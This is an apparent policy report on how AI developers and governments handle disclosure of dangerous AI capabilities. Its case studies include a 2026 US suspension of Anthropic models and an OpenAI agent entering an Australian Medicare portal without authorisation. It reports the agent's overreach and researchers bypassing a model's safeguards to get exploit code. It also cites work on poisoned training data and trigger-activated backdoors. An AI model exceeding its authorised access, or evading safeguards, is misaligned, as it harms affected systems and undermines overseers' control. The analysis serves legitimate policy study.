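Allies' dependence became a political issue over 18 days in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

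The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

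Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would obey, but objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a general rule of recalling products over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. It later found in tests that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, so these tests need independent confirmation. If they are right, the order took a useful model away from America's allies without denying anyone the ability to find and exploit these flaws.

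On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. That group numbered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with the testing and a significant amount of compute. The uncertainty remains because, as Bove notes, the government could still turn Anthropic's models off whenever it sees fit. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig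 advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

The order alarmed some European politicians. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that others can disconnect a dependent nation overnight, and the British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* relays both reactions from Euronews). Few hospitals can have depended on the model three days after its release, and the alarm was about what a similar order might do once they did.

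The order strengthened an existing European movement for technological sovereignty. The European Commission had presented plans for it a week earlier, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which relays a Politico report. President Trump's conduct over Greenland and trade had already given Europeans reasons to want less American technology.

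### The search for substitutes

Japan's Sakana AI markets its Fugu Ultra system to customers with this worry. The system splits a difficult task among other companies' models and combines their work. In *Sakana Fugu*, the company claims performance on a par with Fable 5 "without the risk of export controls". This marketing claim about export controls is only partly true. If Washington blocks one model, Fugu Ultra can switch to another. But Axios reports that it uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts. An order covering all of them would therefore leave it with much weaker ones.

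Chinese open-weight models offer more independence, because nobody can switch off a copy a customer has already downloaded. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while the American order was in force. Louie reports in *TAI #210* that it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 60 for Fable 5, and that its predecessor had scored 40 ten weeks earlier. The order removed the strongest competitor for two weeks, but it didn't cause the release, which came just four days after it.

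The Italian company Domyn announced Europa, an open model for all 24 official languages of the European Union. Domyn had already worked with the American chipmaker Nvidia to build a supercomputer, so a European model may still need American hardware.

Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe should respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint European investment modelled on Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't build a competitor to Mythos or Fable 5, and preferred contracts that guarantee access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that France's Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power. On that evidence, Röttger's plan is more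 realistic for the next few years, though a contract with an American company won't help if the US government forbids the company to deliver.

The order does not explain why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after OpenAI's agents broke in that July. The controls had ended by then, and Hugging Face blames the safeguards of the commercial models it tried first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The stricter filter from June may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

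With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own computers also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack. This American company reached the same conclusion as the European politicians, although no foreign government was involved.

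### Dependence as leverage

Other countries' dependence also gives the leader power. The United States could offer reliable access to its best models in return for help with chip controls, which need Dutch and Japanese cooperation. It might also win concessions by threatening to withdraw access, though customers will tolerate less if they have good alternatives.

Suppose a European company gains 100 a year from an American model and would gain 85 from a substitute. A sudden cut-off would cost it 200, or 40 if it had been paying 5 a year to keep a backup ready. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is below about 3 percent, the company does best to rely on the American model alone. Between 3 and 25 percent, it should pay for the backup, and above 25 percent it should switch to the substitute. If a better substitute would bring in 92 a year, the threshold for switching falls from 25 to 7.5 percent.

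An 18-day shutdown could easily push a customer's estimate above 3 percent, so backups are a more likely response than a mass departure. The example also shows that leverage over allies shrinks as the lead narrows, because when American models are only slightly better, even a small risk of losing access to them is enough to drive customers away.

The June order was a poor use of this power. Washington acted on security grounds and wasn't asking its allies for anything, so it lost some of their trust without gaining a concession. Axios concludes that each move to protect the American lead gives rivals another reason to find a way around it. That is a fair warning about models, which are much easier to replace than chips, but it is too sweeping as a general claim, because the chip controls have imposed a shortage on China that it can't quickly get around.

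Still, the country that made the mistake in June was better off than the countries that suffered from it. If the United States trailed, it would be in Europe's place, with China as its supplier. Free Chinese models might not solve that problem. According to The Decoder, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen has warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

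### Planning without assuming a lead

Some precautions are worth taking whichever country is ahead. Frelinger and Mueller build their AGI Rideout strategy from such precautions and model it on the stabilisation of the Cold War. In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it will survive to retaliate, which removes the pressure to launch at the first warning. A resilient AI industry and defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons would do something similar. In Schneider's terms, they would let a country keep much of the capability while reducing the vulnerability.

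The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible. It isn't a plan to win the race or to slow it down. A leader with working fallbacks has less reason to strike first in a crisis. At parity, both countries would have less to gain from a surprise attack. A trailing country would have more time to catch up, because its rival would find it harder to turn better AI into a quick victory.

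Resilience would reduce the leader's margin. If compute triples every year, setting aside a tenth of it as spare capacity puts a developer about five weeks behind where it would have been. That is almost a fifth of a half-year lead, but the delay doesn't grow. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI will dominate all the others might refuse to accept even that delay. Frelinger and Mueller think this conviction is what makes an all-out race so dangerous.

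## What is gained and lost by revealing a dangerous capability?

The country with the best AI models is usually the first to learn that AI can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a common type of computer system. It then must decide whom to tell. A warning gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to protect themselves, but it can also deprive the leader's spies of a useful tool and help a rival catch up. The leader should usually tell its government and the defenders who can act, and should rarely reveal how it obtained the capability. A public warning is harder to judge, because its value depends on how many people can act on it.

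### The problem with secret weapons

Armed forces have faced this choice for much longer than AI companies. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study "clandestine capabilities", which work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw fails once the enemy repairs the flaw. A state that hides such a capability can't deter anyone with it, because its rivals don't know how strong the state is. If it reveals the capability, they may find a countermeasure. It could make a vague claim about the capability, but its rivals might think it was bluffing.

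Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal these capabilities. Green and Long argue that revealing one can benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary can respond. A state can accept the risk of revealing a capability if it has others that serve the same purpose, or if the adversary would need years to counter it.

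*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives two extreme cases, one favouring secrecy and the other disclosure. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing for interfering with Soviet command systems. Nothing else could replace it and the Soviets could have countered it fairly easily, so secrecy was the obvious choice. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which exposed Soviet lies about the attack. This ability was useful but not unique, and changing their procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets.

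The Cold War contest over submarines shows how the right choice about revealing a capability can change. In the 1960s the US Navy could track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about the research, Long explains that American officials kept the tracking secret because it gave unusually good warning of a major war and they expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily. Then John Walker's spy ring in the Navy told the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them.

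The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track Soviet submarines. In the 1980s its admirals discussed that ability much more openly, including in testimony to Congress, because they were now confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

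A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. It let the Soviets learn that the technology was real but fed them false technical information, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can prove its ships' missiles could hit a target from a certain distance without revealing the missiles' technical data.

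### Revealing a capability on purpose

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, a study for the defence think tank CSBA, suggests five things to consider before revealing a capability:

- how much the rival thinks it changes the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy would react
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort that would take
- how soon the revealing state could take the next step

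The last of these favours a country whose lead is secure, because a developer about to finish a better model loses less by describing its current one.

Mahnken also points out that secrecy has drawbacks. The security around the F-117 stealth aircraft was expensive. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun so secretly that it had little chance to work out how best to use it, and the gun had minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War.

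Some of Mahnken's suggestions would be dangerous if applied to AI. He thinks a state might hint at a capability it doesn't have, or display a technological dead end, so that its rival wastes money on a response. A false claim about an AI breakthrough could instead persuade the rival to race harder. It would also lead hospitals and banks at home to spend money protecting themselves against a danger that didn't exist.

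Researchers disagree about revealing capabilities in a crisis. Long thinks it usually achieves little, because the adversary can back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. Mahnken also prefers peacetime. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the think tank CSIS, use a formal model to identify three situations in which it makes sense:

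- A much stronger state can show a new weapon instead of moving forces, if its rival has underestimated it.
- A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival can remind the rival of the risks.
- A state whose weapons have performed badly in another war can show that it is stronger than it looks.

The two views are compatible, because revealing a capability can both end a crisis and use up the capability. Long's warning matters more for cyberattacks. If the United States proved during a confrontation over Taiwan that its AI could break into a Chinese command system, China might hesitate, but it could start fixing the system the same day.

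The effect of revealing a capability also depends on when the leader will be able to use it. A rival may become more cautious if the weapon is ready now, but if it learns that the leader will become much stronger next year, it may be tempted to attack before then.

### Why AI is different

The US government owned its stealth aircraft and decided who could know about them, but private companies build frontier AI models and advertise new abilities to attract customers and investors. E.J. Herold, who has worked for NATO and IBM, says on the International Security podcast that the technology industry isn't inclined to secrecy, though its companies learn it quickly when they work for armed forces.

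A company gains publicity from revealing a dangerous capability, an intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw secret to exploit it, and a hospital wants to know about the flaw immediately. If the company or the agency decides alone, it is likely to give too little weight to the hospital's interests.

In Green and Long's cases, a countermeasure was only a loss for the state that had revealed its secret. AI differs because it can find flaws in software that both countries use. If China repairs its computers after an American warning, American spies lose a way in, but American companies can repair the same flaw. The leader in AI should therefore want some of the countermeasures that a Cold War government would have feared.

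Rivals can copy a revealed AI capability as well as counter it. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from testing all the others, and OpenAI's o1 may have helped its competitors in this way. But this knowledge is more useful when it is surprising. If AI hacking skills have been improving for years, China learns little from news of a somewhat better hacking model. It would learn much more from news that an unexpected training method had produced a sudden jump.

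### What to reveal, and to whom

A leader can reveal four main things: that a capability exists, how strong it is, how the developer obtained it, and the model weights. The table shows what the leader, or the company that built the model, gives away by sharing each with different groups.

| Who learns it | That it exists | How strong it is | How the developer obtained it | The weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
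| Own government | Very little | The company's freedom from scrutiny | Trade secrets, if officials leak them | Another copy for spies to steal |
| Allies | A hint that may reach rivals | What the leader could do to their systems | A short cut for their companies | Control over how they use the model |
| Defenders | A hint that may reach rivals | A guide for attackers, if it leaks | Trade secrets that rarely help with repairs | The whole capability, if one copy leaks |
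| Rivals | Proof that the goal is reachable | The size of the lead | Months of research | The whole capability |
| The public | The same proof, for rivals and criminals | The size of the lead, and a guide for criminals | Months of research, for every rival | The whole capability, permanently |

Rivals can read whatever the public reads, so a public announcement helps them at least as much as telling them directly would. The method is the worst thing to include in a warning, because it helps competitors a great deal and does little for the people being warned. A hospital, for example, needs to know which machines to protect first, and the strength of the capability is a better guide to that than how the model was trained.

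Defenders may gain most from the flaws the model finds. A developer can tell a software company about a flaw in its product without explaining how the model found it. This still carries a risk, because attackers can compare the versions of the program before and after the fix to locate the flaw. Customers who install the fix late may be in more danger for a while than if nobody had found the flaw.

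Sharing a model's weights with defenders would sometimes help them, because an organisation that runs the model on its own computers can keep sensitive data private. For most defenders, access through the developer is safer, provided the developer's safeguards don't block their work.

A warning that reveals no details may fail to convince anyone. A trusted tester could help by confirming that the danger is real without publishing the method. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to have an institution that can work inside AI companies, use their knowledge and protect their intellectual property, and it could fill this role. They note that some of this work may need classified information, which companies don't have.

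Sharing with allies is hard. Long says the Five Eyes countries share intelligence much more easily with one another than with others. A warning that stayed within that group would leave out Japan and the Netherlands, whose help the United States needs to restrict chip sales. Herold gives a starker example from Afghanistan, where a commander might know of a bomb on a road that an allied patrol was about to use, but telling the ally could expose the source. General Stanley McChrystal's approach was to decide first what allies needed to hear, then work out how to protect the source.

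### When does a public warning pay?

Suppose an American company discovers that its new model can break into a common type of industrial control system. An early public warning would prevent 40 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale. It would also save China two months of research, and each month saved would harm the United States by 10 units. American spies would lose the use of the ability, which is worth another 10. The warning's net benefit is 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 units, so the company should give it.

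But many factories can't replace their equipment quickly. If defenders can act on only a quarter of the warning, it averts harm worth only 10, and the net result is 10 − 20 − 10 = −20. The losses stay the same because China learns just as much from a warning that few Americans can use. With these numbers, a public warning is better than silence only if defenders can act on more than three-quarters of it.

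A private briefing may then be better. Suppose the company briefs operators who can prevent four-fifths of the harm that all defenders together could prevent, and the briefing has a 20 percent chance of leaking to China. Suppose also, as in the table, that these operators can protect themselves without a public software update, for instance by disconnecting a machine.

| Choice | Harm averted | Cost of helping China | Own use forfeited | Total |
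|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public warning, defenders can act on all of it | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Public warning, defenders can act on a quarter | 10 | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| Private briefing, defenders can act on a quarter | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A public warning is sometimes better than a private briefing. If every defender could act but the company could reach only a fifth of them privately, the briefing would be worth 2 and the public warning 10. When defenders can act on everything they hear, the briefing is better only if it reaches those who can avert more than 40 percent of the harm. A company can easily brief a few makers of web browsers, but not thousands of small hospitals.

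The leader also has to choose when to warn defenders. If China is six months behind and repairs take two months, the leader could use the capability secretly for four months and still warn defenders in time. Waiting is a gamble, because China might steal the model or develop the capability sooner than expected. If the chance of this is 10 percent each month, it is about 34 percent over four months. If repairs take a year, defenders need the warning immediately, and even then they would be vulnerable for six months after China catches up.

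If the two countries were at parity, deciding whether to reveal a capability would be easier in one respect, because the news would not help the rival develop it sooner. But the rival's hackers would already have the capability, so defenders would get no head start. A trailing country has little to reveal and depends on what the leader is willing to share. This decision is therefore a burden of leading, but other countries would like to be in a position to make it.

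### Keeping whole models secret

A company can avoid many of these decisions by not telling outsiders about its best model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes such unreleased models as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. Companies need time to test a model before selling it. They may also prefer to keep a model to themselves if it speeds up AI research, since selling it would help their competitors do the same research.

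Keeping a model secret protects the lead only if rivals can't steal it. Acharya and Delaney point out that a follower who wants to reach the frontier has to steal a model before its release. As reasons to worry about theft, they note that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with the second of RAND's five security levels, which is well short of what would stop a determined state.

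The worst outcome is that a rival knows the secret and defenders don't. The Walker spy ring led to this outcome by informing the Soviets but not the American public. In the worked example, silence is worth 0 if the secret holds, but if China steals it, the United States loses at least 30 and defenders get no warning. With a 50 percent chance of theft, silence is worth −15 at best. A public warning is then better than silence if defenders can act on more than 37.5 percent of it, half the earlier threshold. The case for telling defenders early is therefore stronger when a company's security is weaker.

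An intruder might also alter a model instead of copying it. Acharya and Delaney cite research in which as few as 100 corrupted training examples could manipulate a model's output. They also cite research on models that pass every safety test but misbehave when a particular trigger appears. If a company used a sabotaged model to help train the next one, the fault could spread. Outside researchers couldn't detect the fault in a model they had never seen.

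Secrecy also keeps information from people on the leader's own side. Green and Long report that in American war games, players without the right clearance hear only that a secret capability exists and will work, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust". People can't plan properly around something they know so little about. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that although preventing theft helps a careful leader keep the time it needs for safety, secrecy may make AI systems harder to understand, and strict security may drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects.

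Acharya and Delaney want companies to tell the government more about their strongest internal models and how they protect them. They also want CAISI, the US testing body, to examine models earlier, and they suggest using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws. The buffer is a good compromise because it keeps the model from the public while giving defenders much of the benefit, though it increases the number of people and computers a spy could target. Government access is also risky because officials who learn of a valuable software flaw may want to use it instead of letting the company repair it, so someone responsible for defence should have a say in that decision.

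A leader has more to lose by opening its models to a rival, even if only to prove that it is keeping an agreement. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, finds that proof of compliance can expose other capabilities when a technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. AI is becoming such a technology, since one model can write software for a shop and search for flaws in a power station. War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* describes a warning from the 1990s, when Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared exposing information that could endanger him, which made the United States more suspicious.

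### Should the leader share its safety methods?

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was probably beneficial. He was more worried about sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities, because this could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrives. To win, a developer might then have to skip any precaution that caused a delay. The same openness could also stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself, so Bostrom didn't conclude that secrecy was always better.

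His concern is strongest if a leader would use its extra time for safety. If it would race further ahead instead, keeping its methods secret protects its power but doesn't make anyone safer. In the race models, too, information about a rival can increase or reduce the danger.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that countries publish their alignment methods, which help make AI do what its developers intend, and keep secret the methods that make it more capable. If the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers, publishing it instead of classifying it would make other countries less likely to lose control of their AI, which would make everyone safer. According to the proposal, the United States would still keep its lead, because alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models.

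One objection to the proposal is that safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, makes the model better behaved but also much more useful. Because many methods improve both, the proposal is to publish tools that mainly improve safety, remove sensitive details from mixed methods where possible, and otherwise accept a small loss.

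That is a reasonable reply, but it contradicts the proposal's claim that sharing costs "nothing strategically". Even a pure safety method can help a rival by letting it use AI that it would otherwise be afraid to use. Suppose a disaster in a Chinese laboratory would do 1,000 units of harm to the United States, and an American safety method would lower the chance of one from 10 to 6 percent. Sharing the method is then worth 40 units to the United States. If it also saves China a month, and that sets the United States back 10 units, the net gain is 30. But if China becomes bolder and the chance rises back to 9 percent, sharing is worth only 10 units and the United States breaks even.

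Some safety work also shouldn't be fully public. Under the proposal, developers would publish the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those results can show criminals how to get around the model's safeguards, so developers should fix the weaknesses first or share the details privately. The proposal also includes tests that anyone can run, but developers can tune their models to public tests, so some of the tests should stay secret.

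The proposal assumes that governments will take over the most advanced AI projects and that their agencies wouldn't share safety methods voluntarily. Legislatures would have to force them to share, and an independent authority would decide what counts as safety. Persuading China to do the same would be harder, but the United States could benefit from sharing some methods even if China shared none, because a Chinese AI system that escaped control could harm Americans too. A trailing country has at least as much reason to share, since the leader will be the first to run the AI systems that are hardest to control.

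## How have developers and governments handled disclosure so far?

In 2026 AI companies disclosed their models' capabilities much sooner than they reported incidents involving them. Anthropic gave software makers access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks before it told the public about the model. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks before releasing it. But after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health data portal, the company took at least ten weeks to tell the Australian government. Some American states and the European Union now require certain reports. The United States and China have also agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly what counts as one.

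### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described the model Mythos Preview and a programme for using it to repair software. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and said it did not plan to release the model to everyone. It had also been discussing the model's uses in attack and defence with US officials. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

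Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It published technical details only for flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April.

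Rivals learned little from this disclosure about how to build such a model. Anthropic attributed the hacking skills to general ability in coding and reasoning, which suggests that a developer who keeps improving those abilities will also end up with a model that is good at hacking. That is a hint, but Chinese developers were already working hard on coding because customers pay for it.

In a 22 May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table shows what happened to the serious flaws in those projects.

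| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers (some without a check) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

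Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the figures, and the published counts are slightly inconsistent. Up to 175 of the 530 reported flaws had gone to maintainers unchecked, so at most about 740 of the 1,094 confirmed flaws should still be unreported, but Anthropic gave the number as 827. Different ways of rating severity might explain the gap.

The low number of patches is less suspicious, because the finder of a flaw customarily keeps the details private for 90 days so that the maker can fix it, and Anthropic's report came only 45 days after the announcement. Several maintainers said they had too few people to keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Anthropic's weaker public model, Opus 4.7. Glasswing therefore gave a large head start to companies with paid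 security staff and a much smaller one to volunteers, who maintain software that many of those companies also use.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools, far more than the 200 or so partners. The company also expected many others to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. On 6 October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access to applications from security teams. That was half a year after the announcement, about as long as China's usual lag, although defenders without access had been able to use weaker models in the meantime.

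Anthropic could have given more defenders access to its tools sooner. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren argues that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, wants the government to pay for access if companies find it too expensive. He also notes reports that unauthorised people had already gained access to restricted models.

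Those reports show why it is hard to decide who should get access. If each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 5 percent with 50 partners and 18 percent with 200. But if attackers are getting access anyway, keeping honest hospitals out protects nobody. Ferren's case becomes stronger as the follower gets closer, because the restrictions then have less time to do any good.

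### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It confirmed that rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full hacking skills.

OpenAI warned people before the tests were conclusive, which gave defenders 27 days' notice instead of the two they would have had if it had waited until it was sure. But a danger rating doesn't identify what to repair. A hospital that read the August statement could hurry its software updates and check its backups, as the Five Eyes agencies had advised in June, but it couldn't tell from the statement which of its machines were vulnerable. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, could search their own code for flaws and fix them.

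China probably learned even less from the Astra warning than from the Mythos announcement, because by August it was already public knowledge that an American model could find unknown flaws in well-protected software. Rivals mainly learned from the warning that OpenAI had such a model too.

OpenAI decides for itself what Critical means and when a model has reached that level. Its motives are also mixed, because a frightening rating can hurt a company with regulators but impress customers. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and the same suspicion applies to OpenAI's rating. Outside testers such as Irregular make the rating more believable, though Irregular did its testing together with OpenAI.

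### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, one to three months later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days.

That second delay is hard to justify as strategic caution. To investigate a break-in, a government needs to know when it happened, which system the agent entered and what the agent did there. These details wouldn't help a Chinese developer build a better model. They might help hackers find a weak portal, but OpenAI could have told the Australian government privately. During a delay, records of the intrusion may disappear, and others may get in through the same weakness.

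| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company revealed | A new capability and many flaws | A danger rating | An intrusion by its agent |
| Who heard first | Selected software makers | The public | The Australian government |
| When | Weeks before the public announcement | 27 days before release | 72 to 101 days after the intrusion |
| What defenders could do | Find and repair flaws | Take general precautions | Investigate, late |
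| What a rival could learn | Good coding models become good hackers | OpenAI has such a model too | Almost nothing |

The companies were slowest to disclose the information that would have harmed the country least. A company has its own reasons to delay admitting a break-in, since doing so brings investigators, whereas announcing a powerful model brings it attention.

### Did the Mythos announcement help China?

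Five months later, security minister Chen Yixin warned about Claude and GPT, in the clearest statement from a senior Chinese official. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), he also warned that certain nations and groups could now "execute complex hacking tasks". He was writing about AI in general, which he presented as a threat to China's security and political system.

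Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has since proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. This suggests that the government sees these tools as valuable or dangerous, but not that it changed its view because of Mythos.

Chinese developers have explained their progress differently. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was due in November, fell behind schedule, and one source told Reuters that new US limits on renting chips abroad could delay its release until early 2027 or later. If chips determine when a Chinese company can finish its next model, knowing what Anthropic's model can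 do won't help it finish much sooner.

None of this shows that disclosing Mythos sped up Chinese work. Kimi K3 came out three months after the announcement, but its hacking skills were closer to the older Opus 4.6's than to Mythos's. The lag in cyber skills did narrow between 2025 and July 2026 in AISI's tests, but either a Chinese effort to catch up with Mythos or general progress in coding could explain that. The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese lab had changed its plans after 7 April, or if a lab's models had suddenly improved at hacking but not at other kinds of programming.

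China benefited when Anthropic reported flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, because the repairs protect Chinese servers as well as American ones.

### What the rules require

The US government mostly relies on promises. The White House's cyber review of new models before release, which became public in August, is voluntary. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. Neither arrangement requires a company to tell anyone about a dangerous capability.

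California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can keep these documents out of public records.

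The Medicare case shows large gaps in the law. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. An agent that enters a portal without causing harm would count only if it also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report would go to California, which has no duty to pass it on to Australia. The deadline also starts at discovery, so it cannot shorten the months in which nobody notices an intrusion. If OpenAI found the intrusion after 25 August, telling Australia on 10 September would have been within a 15-day limit.

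New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a stricter limit of 72 hours. Under that limit, a company that discovered an incident on 31 August would have had to report it by 3 September.

The European Union has the strongest powers to require disclosure. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales. But these duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. They may not cover a model that an American lab uses only for its own research, even if it is the most capable in the world.

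### The US–China incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

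At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and commits to the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has "in November".

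Deciding what to report is the difficult part. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the one in Australia would qualify under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

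Triolo's threshold would cause more false alarms, but it would also give the two governments practice using the channel. Using it for the first time in a real emergency would be risky, because neither would know how the other normally reports.

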